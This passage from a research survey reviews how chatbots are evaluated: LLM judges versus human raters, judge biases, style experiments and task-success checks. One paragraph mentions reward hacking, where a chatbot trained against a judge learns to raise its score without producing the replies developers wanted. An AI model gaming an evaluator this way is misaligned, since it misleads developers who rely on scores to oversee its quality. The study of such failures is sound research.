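Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same series, did much worse on a different task. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), it rated 50 samples from a collection of everyday written dialogues. Even after extensive work on the prompts, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The difference cannot all be credited to the newer model, because the Opus 5 test used fixed labels, and choosing between labels is generally easier than judging how well a reply matches a style.

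*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 often matched human judgments of which voice assistants did better, but not the human scores. Both models recorded far fewer safety problems than people did. An evaluator could therefore use such a judge to compare two versions of an assistant, but not to decide whether either meets a standard that people set.

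### Why the figures vary so much

Averaging can make a judge look far more accurate than it is on single conversations. In *Dialogue You Can Trust*, Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) reported a correlation of 0.99 between GPT-4o's coherence ratings and people's. GPT-4o had also written the replies, aiming for levels of coherence from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In a discussion of the ethics of biotechnology, for example, the reply at the lowest level was a remark about how dolphins sleep. The correlation is between the average ratings at each level. It shows that GPT-4o and people can both tell an irrelevant remark from a relevant one, but not that they would agree on which of two reasonable replies is more coherent.

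The same team also tested how well GPT-4o detected faults, such as contradictions and incorrect facts, in individual turns from the ABC-Eval conversations. Its overall accuracy was close to that of people. But when the two human raters disagreed, the scoring used whichever answer matched GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o could not be marked wrong on those turns. People were still significantly better at detecting incorrect facts.

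The same judge can follow human ratings much more closely on one set of conversations than on another. *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (2023) reports that G-Eval with GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of coherence on the conversations that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected to test FED, but only 0.28 on a set from an earlier dialogue challenge. Correlations tend to be high when a test includes both very good and very bad systems. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a Gemma 4 judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 or more on each group of qualities, across 100 samples from five different speech systems.

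When people rate nearly every response highly, a judge can often match their scores by chance. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge with people on emotional support dialogues from two versions of a chatbot. For one version, their scores matched 70% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.57. For the other, their scores matched 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19 because people had rated that version so highly that most of the agreement could have arisen by chance.

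In the table above, the yes/no judge did better than the one with a 1–5 scale at every level of human agreement, partly because a guess between two answers is right more often than a guess among five. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* also found that asking the yes/no judge to explain its answer lowered its correlation with content ratings from 0.40 to 0.23. Explanations help evaluators check a judge's decisions, but they may not improve them.

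Few studies test whether the result depends on who provides the ratings. Narayanan (2026) did so in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five online workers had rated separately. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Xiao and colleagues used the same summaries.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and online workers | Experts and online workers |
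|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The online workers' ratings were reliable by the usual standard but had almost nothing in common with the experts'. One worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, which suggests that the workers weren't answering carelessly. Their ratings depended partly on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, whereas the experts' ratings clearly distinguished the systems. The study doesn't establish why, and the two groups differed in method as well as expertise, since the experts had rated the summaries twice and seen each other's first scores.

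Larger judge models did not agree more closely with the workers. From the smallest model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the workers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. Narayanan used only one family of models and tested them on summaries, not conversations. But the result means that a reported correlation with human ratings is incomplete unless the evaluator also identifies the raters.

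Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. Zhang and Traum describe their model judges as statistically indistinguishable from human ones, but 20 dialogues were too few to detect a modest difference. Bonzi and colleagues used even fewer dialogues, with a sample of 12.

### Judges in other languages

MEDAL is the broadest test of language models as judges outside English. Its 600 conversations are in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Mendonça and colleagues gave 12 language models the same guidelines that the human annotators used. Across all six languages, Spearman correlations with human ratings of overall quality ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.475 for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 reached about 0.46.

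Half of the judges were models that reason at length before they answer. These did better in four of the six comparisons within a model family, most clearly for DeepSeek, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.40. For GPT-5 and Qwen3, however, the version without extended reasoning did slightly better. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, but the results suggest that more reasoning does not always bring a judge's ratings closer to people's.

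Language models used as judges were good at recognizing conversations without faults but much worse at finding faulty ones. Mendonça and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked conversations that had a fault) and recall (the share of faulty conversations that the judge marked). For lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the best judges scored below 0.4. Human annotators were significantly better than the best judge at detecting every kind of fault except text that was hard to interpret.

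OpenAI's models did about equally well in all six languages, while DeepSeek-V3 was much weaker in Spanish and French. Differences between languages are hard to interpret because the human annotation also varied. For incoherence, agreement between the two annotators (alpha) was 0.59 in English but only 0.24 in Portuguese, and German and Spanish had one annotator each. A judge could therefore score lower in Portuguese only because the human ratings were less reliable.

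The choice of conversations may also have favoured some judges. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for faults in about 36,000 conversations, then chose a balanced sample for people to label. Faults that GPT-4.1 tends to miss are probably rare in that sample, so the results for GPT-4.1 and similar models may look better than they should.

Chatbots are also less reliably fluent outside English. Some German replies by chatbots based on Qwen2.5 contained Chinese or English words. Mendonça and colleagues removed conversations that mixed languages in this way from the test because simple rules can detect them. Evaluators may need only a linguistic measure to find this kind of fault.

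A judge may also favor one language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges choose between two answers to a question. One judge, M-Prometheus-14B, was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English, even when the difference in perplexity between the two answers was the same. Familiarity with the wording, as measured by perplexity, therefore did not fully explain the judge's preference for English. Such a preference could bias comparisons of a chatbot's performance across languages.

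### Preference for a judge's own style

A model may give high scores to text that resembles its own if its idea of good writing comes from the same training as its writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own answers even when they had detailed criteria to follow. The effect was stronger when the judge correctly recognized an answer as its own. It also grew with answer length in tests on health questions and programming, possibly because long answers are harder to check.

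One theory is that judge models favor their own answers because they give higher ratings to predictable text. The study tested this by looking only at answers with low perplexity for the judge, meaning answers it could predict well. On an index where values above 1 indicate self-preference, the result was still 1.48 for programming but only 1.03 for health questions. Predictability may account for most of the self-preference on health questions but not on programming.

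Judges can also favour features that have little to do with the quality of a conversation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a preference for certain formatting styles, such as headings and bold text, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction. The preference for long answers varied between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another. A person chatting with an airline would probably find a reply with headings less natural than a plain sentence, but a judge that favours such formatting might score it higher.

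A judge that agrees well with people may agree less well after developers train a chatbot to maximize the judge's scores, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the cases where the judge and people differ. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* gives examples of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without producing the kind of reply the developers wanted.

A judge model may give high scores to answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates the two explanations by using tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Naturalness can't be checked this way, so the evaluator needs human ratings of the same conversations. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), three trained annotators rated emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues that GPT-4o had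 also judged. GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by about the same amount for its own dialogues as for those of other models.

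## Experiments that change how the chatbot talks

*Interpersonal coordination in communication* found that conversations between people were rated slightly more natural when the speakers' language styles were more similar. The similarity may have made the conversations feel natural, but people who felt at ease may also have started to talk alike, or an easy subject may have made them both feel at ease and talk alike. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the language themselves and randomly assign people to different versions.

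### A friendly chatbot and a direct one

Derner and colleagues compared a friendly and a direct version of a chatbot called NAVI in an experiment with 470 people in the United States. Each participant imagined arriving at the main station of an unfamiliar capital without a phone or documents, and had to work out which of 15 buildings on a map was the embassy. The researchers randomly assigned 155 participants to ask the friendly version for directions and 157 to ask the direct version. The other 158 formed a control group that read written instructions one step at a time instead.

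Both versions of NAVI ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and their prompts contained the same route: west to a church, north to the town hall, east to a castle, and then to the embassy just west of it. The friendly version was told to give warm, helpful and polite replies, and the direct version was told to be brief and curt. The prompts clearly produced the intended styles, which LIWC's word categories distinguished. The friendly version used "great" 319 times, compared with eight for the direct version.

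| Outcome | Direct | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 95.9 | 101.9 |
| Found the embassy | 62% | 76% |
| "The conversation felt natural and human-like" (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.12 |
| NAVI helped with the task (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 6.16 |
| Would have preferred to ask a person (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 3.79 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in satisfaction runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points, and for the gain in success from 4 to 24 percentage points. Style explained about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

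There is only weak evidence that a friendly style makes people more satisfied without making the conversation more natural. The satisfaction score is the sum of 19 answers on a seven-point scale, so a gain of six points is about 0.3 per answer. Naturalness rose by 0.2 on a single question, which is a noisier measure. Some of the satisfaction items, such as "I felt that we could laugh easily together", also favour a friendly chatbot almost by definition. Derner and colleagues' result does not rule out a small effect on naturalness.

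Because users were randomly assigned to a version, the differences in satisfaction and success are unlikely to be due to who was in each group. But the experiment compared two whole prompts, which differed in more than tone. If a user was confused, the friendly version was supposed to repeat the directions from the beginning and make sure the user had understood. It could also add local tips. The direct version was instructed not to suggest any follow-up or clarification.

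That last instruction may have mattered a lot. The map had more than one church and more than one castle, and both versions were supposed to specify the right one only if the user asked. The friendly version could have led users to ask by ending its reply with an offer of more help, while the direct version was not allowed to prompt them. Derner and colleagues suggest instead that warmth encouraged people to keep going, but users of the friendly version did not send significantly more messages. A researcher could test whether tone alone improves success by giving both versions the same rules for repeating and offering help, and varying only the wording.

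The control group found the embassy more often than either chatbot group. Derner and colleagues think this is because asking questions and reading replies took more effort than following simple instructions. They may be right, but the control group also started with more information. Its eight written steps included the details that distinguished the right church, town hall and castle from similar buildings, which chatbot users had to ask for. The result shows that a complete list of directions worked better than a chatbot that gave some of them only on request.

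In the same experiment, people who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy. How often people used chatbots was not randomly assigned, so these correlations could reflect age, patience or many other things. Success had no significant relation to satisfaction once style and the other measured factors were taken into account.

Users did not generally adopt NAVI's style. The style embeddings of the two user groups' messages had a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the chatbots had written to them in very different styles. Some LIWC categories correlated between users and NAVI, including numbers (0.39), but the directions already contained numbers, such as "four blocks".

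### Changing one feature by degrees

An older experiment, *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), came closer to isolating single features. It tested 28 versions of a small chatbot that predates today's language models. The versions differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely their replies related to the user's last message, and how often they asked questions. More than 100 online workers chatted with each version for six turns while playing an invented character, then rated it.

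The researchers changed most of these features at the moment the chatbot chose its next word:

score of a word = log-probability + weight × feature

For repetition, the feature is 1 if the word would complete a pair of words that the chatbot used in an earlier turn, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the likeliest next word has a log-probability of −1 but would repeat such a pair. With a weight of −3.5, which See and colleagues used in most versions, its score falls to −4.5, so an alternative with a log-probability of −3 now ranks above it. For questions, they instead trained the chatbot to follow a setting, such as putting a question mark in seven out of ten replies.

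The table shows some of the results on scales of 1 to 4, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters. The three versions listed below "Less repetition" also have reduced repetition.

| Version | Makes sense | Fluency | Humanness | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.35 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 2.29 |
| Less repetition | 3.58 | 3.53 | 2.40 | 2.82 |
| Somewhat rarer words | 3.54 | 3.45 | 2.44 | 2.96 |
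| Much rarer words | 2.87 | 2.54 | 1.80 | 2.39 |
| More questions | 3.47 | 3.54 | 2.35 | 2.99 |
| A person | 3.68 | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.04 |

Each score is uncertain enough that a gap of less than about 0.3 could easily be due to chance. By that standard, reducing repetition clearly improved fluency, humanness and enjoyment. In the original chatbot's messages, 47% of word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 5% in conversations between people. Repetition is not a grammatical error, but reducing it improved fluency scores because See and colleagues' fluency question was about naturalness, and someone who keeps saying the same thing does not sound natural.

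The gains from somewhat rarer words and from more questions are too small to be sure of, particularly because they come from the best of several settings. The best-liked version asked a question in 66% of its replies, more than twice the rate in human conversations. Even when a version asked one in almost every reply, only 12% of users said it asked too much. If people do most enjoy a chatbot that asks questions more often than humans do, an evaluator who penalized differences from human text would mark down the version people liked best.

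The rating format mattered here too. Users rated versions with rarer words as hardly any more interesting. See and colleagues then showed other workers pairs of finished conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. The workers chose the version with somewhat rarer words over the version with only reduced repetition 76% of the time, and they chose one with slightly rarer words 84% of the time. These workers were outside readers, so the raters differed as well as the format. See and colleagues also suspect that users had rated how interesting the assigned task was.

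The relatedness results are the most useful for judging a linguistic measure. See and colleagues measured relatedness as the embedding similarity between the reply and the user's last message, a common measure of coherence. They raised and lowered this similarity while keeping the other settings the same.

| Average similarity to the user's last message | Makes sense | Listening | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
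| −0.09 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 3.26 |
| 0.14 (not adjusted) | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.55 |
| 0.44 | 3.41 | 3.13 | 3.35 |
| 0.67 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| 0.73 | 2.63 | 2.49 | 2.40 |

Ratings were highest at a similarity of 0.14, close to the average of 0.17 for people's replies, and fell as similarity moved above or below 0.14. An evaluator who compared only the first two versions would have concluded that similarity is a good measure of coherence, but comparing only the last four would have led to the opposite conclusion.

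When relatedness was set high, the chatbot produced lists of related words. Asked whether it often went out for coffee, it answered, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." The ratings show that a system can raise its similarity score while making less sense. They do not show that relatedness itself is bad, since a current chatbot could probably stay closer to the user's topic without writing like this.

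See and colleagues had checked 100 examples themselves and judged that the version at 0.44 was less likely to ignore the user, but the workers rated it no better at listening. The researchers suspect that the workers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and bland, unrelated ones less.

Even in this experiment, a change to one feature often changed others. When See and colleagues trained the chatbot to use rarer words, the share of replies with a question fell from 49% at the lowest setting to 9% at the highest. Any difference in ratings between those two versions could come from the words or from the questions. Researchers who vary a feature therefore also need to measure the rest of the text, and linguistic measures are well suited to this.

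### Rewording replies

Researchers can also test the measures themselves by changing a text in a way that should not affect its score and checking whether the score stays the same. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test from the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge. Competing teams had to score English dialogues that a program had paraphrased. The organisers hoped that these scores would correlate with human ratings as closely as scores for the original wording would.

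They also tried translating the dialogues into another language and back, but this often returned nearly the same sentence, which made the test too easy.

The organisers' own simple measure averaged the reply's embedding similarity to the previous turn and its probability under a language model. On single turns, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.34, while the best team reached 0.49 with a combination that included GPT-3.5. On whole dialogues, the organisers' measure did best, with 0.48 to that team's 0.30. But there were only 59 dialogues, so the true correlation for the organisers' measure could easily be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.65.

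One team's language model gave every reply the same score for grammatical correctness, so the team submitted random numbers for that quality instead. It still came second on single turns because the ranking averaged several qualities.

The organisers did not report results for the same dialogues in their original wording, so these figures do not show whether the rewording made the measures less accurate. The challenge's other task included original English dialogues, but it used a different mix of material. The simple measure's correlation for whole English dialogues there was 0.24, half its figure for the paraphrases. Rewording is unlikely to have doubled the correlation, so the two sets of dialogues probably differed in difficulty.

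Another problem is that the organisers reused the human ratings of the original wording for the paraphrases. This is reasonable for coherence, since a good paraphrase answers the same question, but fluency and naturalness depend on the wording. If a program turned "Yes, the flight has a hot meal" into "Affirmative, the flight possesses a heated meal", the old naturalness rating would no longer apply, and a lower score from an automatic measure would be correct. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues also included grammatical correctness among the qualities, and an automatic paraphraser can introduce errors. A paraphrase test of fluency or naturalness therefore needs new human ratings.

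### Damaging a dialogue on purpose

In the opposite test, the researcher makes a change that should matter, by adding a known fault to a good dialogue, and checks whether the score falls. *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019) damages dialogues in four ways: it shuffles all the turns, shuffles only one speaker's turns, moves a single turn, or replaces a turn with one from another dialogue.

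A full shuffle, as in Cervone and colleagues' test, is easy to detect. Moving one turn is harder to detect because most of the dialogue stays intact. Real chatbots seldom reply out of order, so neither change looks much like their mistakes. *DEAM* (2022) tries to imitate the faults chatbots do make by converting the dialogue into a representation of its meaning, altering that representation, and turning the result back into sentences.

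*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested how well seven language models used as judges detected 14 kinds of damage. It counted damage as detected if the judge's score fell by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the kind. The table shows how often four of the judges detected some of these kinds of damage.

| Damage | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 Chat | WizardLM |
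|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 62% | 39% | 43% | 13% |
| Contradictory reply | 53% | 10% | 53% | 28% |
| Repetition within a reply | 13% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Unnatural paraphrase | 31% | 45% | 7% | 1% |
| Turns in random order | 44% | 54% | 16% | 0% |
| One turn replaced | 49% | 73% | 8% | 0% |
| Turns duplicated | 23% | 10% | 67% | 3% |

All of these models are long outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. But the results show that a damage test can reveal failures that a correlation misses. WizardLM's coherence scores had a respectable 0.54 correlation with human ratings, but it detected none of the 200 shuffled dialogues. A judge can apparently match human ratings by responding to features other than coherence that good dialogues share.

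Finding repetition also takes no judgement. A program that compares each turn with the earlier ones would find every exact copy, whereas GPT-3.5 missed about 90% of the dialogues with duplicated turns. Results from See and colleagues suggest that users mind repetition a good deal.

However, the detection rates depend on the threshold. WizardLM's score was the probability it assigned to "Yes" rather than "No" when prompted about a quality. If the score was 0.95 for an original dialogue and 0.85 for the shuffled copy, the ranking would have been correct, but the drop of 0.1 would not have counted as a detection. A fairer comparison between judges would also report how often each judge scored the original higher by any amount.

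A damage test also assumes that readers find the damaged dialogue worse. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) checks this by asking people to score the altered texts too. As *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains, the method puts the automatic and human scores on the same scale and compares how much each changes. If removing the word "hot" from the Oslo dialogue doesn't change people's coherence ratings but lowers a measure by 0.3, the measure is too sensitive. If swapping two answers lowers people's ratings by 0.5 but the measure by only 0.1, it is not sensitive enough.

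The checklists tested 25 automatic measures across six text-generation tasks, using 34 templates for altering text. The measures' scores often differed from people's judgments of even simple changes. Unlike a correlation with human ratings, these results show which kinds of fault a measure scores wrongly, so an evaluator can choose one that handles the faults that matter for a particular chatbot.

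### Do people notice?

People can also fail a damage test. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by text message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people, while another pair discussed a different cartoon. In four 30-second periods, the software secretly crossed the two conversations, so that each student exchanged messages with someone from the other pair and might suddenly read about a celebrity who was not in their cartoon.

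When the researchers described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all of them expected the listener to notice. In one study, the pairs looked for differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon, and in the other they discussed which of the people they would like to spend a day with. After the conversations, the researchers told participants that half of all conversations had been crossed and offered them three dollars for a correct guess about their own. Across both studies, 21 of the 34 participants who gave consistent answers said their conversation had been crossed. Of the 26 whose transcripts contained clear evidence of crossing, 18 said so.

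Even these figures probably overstate how many noticed. Galantucci and Roberts also tested 20 participants whose conversations were not crossed, and six of them believed theirs had been. If 30% of people would report a crossing even without one, only about half of those in the crossed conversations actually noticed.

Outside readers did much better. Four people, each given a mixture of crossed and normal transcripts, misjudged only one of the 20 crossed transcripts in the first study and four of the 20 in the second. But they knew about the crossings before they started, had no time limit and did not have to write replies. The participants were busy with a task and had no reason to suspect anything. The gap therefore reflects whether people knew to look for crossings as well as whether they took part in the conversation. A third group reading the transcripts without any warning would have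 helped to separate these two effects.

These were conversations between people, and people who know they are talking to a chatbot may be more alert to nonsense. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners expect a message to be relevant and find a way to make sense of it, and that pointing out a misunderstanding can be socially awkward. The awkwardness should matter less with a chatbot, but the expectation of relevance could apply just as well. If so, a program that flagged every misplaced message would agree closely with forewarned readers and much less closely with the people who had been chatting.

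## Evaluating chatbots that complete a task

When a chatbot is asked to book a flight or turn on a lamp, an evaluator can check the airline's database or the lamp to see whether it succeeded. The evaluator then doesn't need ratings or text measures to estimate success, but they may still show how much effort the user had to make, or whether the user would use the chatbot again.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and effort

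*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) introduced the best-known framework for combining these kinds of evidence. Designed for spoken dialogue systems, the framework predicts user satisfaction from whether the user and the system exchanged the right information and how much effort the exchange took.

To measure success, the evaluator writes a key for each task. For a train enquiry, it might be "from Torino, to Milano, in the evening, at 8 p.m." The evaluator compares the key with the information the two sides had exchanged by the end, and calculates kappa to allow for lucky matches. In an invented example, a system matches 79.5% of the key's values over 100 dialogues, where chance alone would match 7.9%, and kappa is 0.78. A cost is anything the evaluator wants less of, such as time, the number of utterances, or repairs, in which the speakers sort out a misunderstanding. The formula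 is

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

N converts each figure to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, so that seconds, repairs and kappas are on the same scale. The evaluator asks a group of users to rate their satisfaction, then uses regression to find the weights α and w that best predict their ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented users of two train timetable systems. System A asks the user to confirm each detail before continuing, while system B mentions the details in its next question. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and the two together explain 92% of the variation in satisfaction.

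One of these users gets the right train after 10 repair utterances. Kappa is 1 for this dialogue, which is 0.73 standard deviations above average, and 10 repairs is 0.69 below average:

performance = 0.40 × 0.73 − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.83

The satisfaction ratings average 2.75 with a standard deviation of 1.84, so the predicted rating is 2.75 + 0.83 × 1.84 = 4.3. The table compares this user with two others.

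| Success (kappa) | Repair utterances | Performance | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 | −0.44 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 18 | −0.61 | 1.6 | 1 |

The second user got everything right but was as unhappy as the third, who got most of it wrong. System A is more successful on average than system B (0.83 to 0.66), but B scores higher on the formula (0.44 to −0.44) because it needs fewer repairs, although the difference in formula scores falls just short of significance. The weights describe what pleases users, which isn't always what the evaluator should want. A railway, for example, might still prefer A because it wants its passengers on the right trains.

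Once the weights are known, the evaluator can predict satisfaction without another survey. The evaluator may not even need to label repairs by hand, since in the invented data, success and the number of utterances would together explain 87% of the variation in satisfaction. But real users may weigh things differently, and Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to another system or task. They also point out that their success measure scores finding a slow local train as highly as finding an express.

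### Satisfying conversations that failed

In *PARADISE*'s example, task success makes people more satisfied. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found no sign of this among people who only read the conversations. Three raters read 150 customer service chats between language models and simulated customers. A program had checked whether each task succeeded, mostly by comparing the shop's or airline's database with what it should have contained.

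The raters' satisfaction ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with success. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because the raters agreed well with each other (alpha of 0.79). Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, almost the same share as in the whole sample (57.3%). Ratings of clarity and helpfulness were no better at predicting success. With only 40 conversations, the true share of failures among those rated as satisfying could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, but even 42% would be alarming for a company that monitored only satisfaction.

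This is probably because "Your refund is on its way" reads the same whether or not anyone has issued a refund. A language model used as a judge had the same problem when it saw only the conversation. When it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations in that test. The information available to the judge made more difference than whether the judge was a person or a program.

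Bodhwani and colleagues also tried to detect failures from a readily available signal, whether the conversation ended normally. This caught every conversation that had broken off but missed the 96.5% of the 1,485 failures that had ended normally.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a stronger link between task completion and satisfaction than *GAUGE* did. People used and rated voice assistants based on different models, and across the models, the share of task steps completed had a correlation of 0.87 with average satisfaction. There were exceptions, such as a system based on GPT-4o-mini that completed more steps than one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash (64% versus 61%) but had a lower average rating (4.27 versus 4.43 out of 6). The contrast with *GAUGE* could be due to the use of averages, which hide most of the variation between single conversations, or to the raters being users, who may have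 noticed failures that a reader would miss.

### High marks for dialogue, low marks for results

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) compared dialogue quality with task completion for nine language models acting as assistants. Each of the 2,620 problems began with a vague request from a simulated user, such as asking when the "big game" was. The assistant had to find out that the user meant the Lakers in October, look up the answer with online tools, and then handle two follow-up requests.

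An LLM judge decided whether the assistant had fully met each request. It also scored the dialogue for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and these scores were combined into a weighted average. The table shows five of the nine assistants.

| Assistant | Dialogue quality (0 to 1) | Requests completed | Dialogues with all three completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
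| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for quality but second to last for completion, while GLM-5.2 ranked seventh for quality and second for completion. Across all nine assistants, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23. With so few assistants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, and leaving out GPT-5.4-mini alone raises the observed correlation to 0.64.

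GPT-5.4-mini got high marks because it used the tools less than any other assistant, which helped its efficiency score, and because what it wrote agreed with what it had found, which helped its consistency score. It could do both without finding what the user wanted. Based on the published averages, the correctness ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the completion ranking, and the consistency ranking had one of −0.12. An evaluator who wants a quality score that tracks task completion should therefore check which measures go into it. Coherence scores have had related problems in other tests. Nearly every assistant got close to full marks for coherence in T1-BENCH, and Dialogue-SWEBench counted progress on the task as part of coherence.

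*ToolTurns* uses a language model, rather than a database check, to judge whether a task was completed. These judgements agreed with people's better (kappa of 0.68) than the quality scores did (0.53). But the model was given only the tool results for the current request, so it may have marked down some correct answers that relied on earlier results.

### What the check gets wrong

Database checks are also sometimes wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. The agent was GPT-5.2, and a program counted a task as done if the database ended in the expected state.

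Users thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program had marked as successes. If both figures treat partial success the same way, users judged the agent successful about as often when the program had marked a success (about 67%) as when it had marked a failure (71%), so the two verdicts were almost unrelated.

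The program probably made some of the mistakes. An agent can solve a problem in a way the answer key doesn't anticipate, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring. The program's yes/no score also doesn't distinguish a half-finished task from a refund the agent correctly refused under company policy. Users could mark that difference in the survey, but they were playing a role and lost nothing if a booking was wrong, so they may have been less careful than real customers. Someone would have to review the disputed conversations by hand to find out which verdict was usually right.

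How well ratings reflect success also depends on when users give them. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users rated a computer-operating assistant when it reported back, and again after looking at the website it was supposed to change. The chance that a successful task got a higher rating than a failed one was 62% the first time and 76% the second, compared with 50% for guessing. An immediate rating partly measures whether the user believes the assistant. But the later ratings were misleading when the user had asked only for a draft, or to review the change first. These users saw an unchanged website, which was the correct result, and their average satisfaction fell to 1.86 out of 5.

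### Silence and style in the smart home

In *Evaluating Subjective Feedback for Internet of Things Dialogues*, Gordon, Georgila and colleagues tried to trace people's opinions of a system to specific things it does. Linguists wrote dialogues between a user and an assistant that controls household devices such as lamps and washing machines. The researchers had 199 online raters rank 232 of these dialogues in sets of five and explain each ranking, which produced over 6,000 comments. The team also labelled the assistant's responses by hand for about 30 features, including whether it acted, asked for confirmation, made a grammatical error or said nothing.

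Misunderstandings were the most common subject, mentioned by 151 raters. Simplicity came up with 130, naturalness with 101 and brevity with 97.

For each set in which a rater mentioned naturalness, the team compared the dialogues the rater had ranked first and last. The top dialogues had an average of 0.35 silent responses, compared with 0.49 in the bottom ones. This was the only significant difference in what the assistant said, and it explained about 2% of the variation. Requests for confirmation were also rarer in the top dialogues (0.25 versus 0.35), but the difference was not quite significant. Grammatical errors made no significant difference, although a few raters complained that they made the dialogues less natural.

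With so many labels, one difference of this size could be luck, but the top dialogues also had fewer silences in the sets where raters mentioned intelligence, personality or pleasantness, which makes luck less likely. This also suggests that raters disliked silence in general rather than connecting it with naturalness, though the comparison can't show which is true because the comments were about whole sets. Silence is still a convenient measure for evaluators because a program can count unanswered messages and fewer is obviously better, whereas sentence length and vocabulary range have no obvious better direction.

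Style is harder to score because raters disagree about it. Some laughed at replies like "roger that" and "mission complete", while about as many disliked them and wanted something more formal. If half the raters give a playful assistant a 5 and half give it a 1, the average is 3, a score no rater gave. Gordon and colleagues suggest building assistants with different styles for different users. Until then, evaluators should report the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

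Differences in taste may also help explain why the raters in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* agreed so poorly about which dialogue was more satisfying. They were told to ignore whether the task had succeeded and to consider things like tone, clarity and how well the system suited the user's way of communicating.

### Customer service

In customer service, companies care about both the result and the impression it leaves. Braggaar and colleagues found that 122 papers on task-oriented chatbots, nearly all from before today's language models, evaluated 109 different qualities. Satisfaction was the most common, and every paper that measured it did so by asking people.

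In one invented example, a customer wants to return some shoes. The chatbot, which chooses from replies that people wrote in advance, asks the customer to rephrase, then admits it can't help and offers to pass the customer to an employee. After a wait of about ten minutes, the employee arranges the return.

A fluency score would be of little use in evaluating this chatbot, because it would mostly measure how well the scriptwriters write. Their wording is best reviewed before launch. A reply can also be well written but wrong, like the one the customer received.

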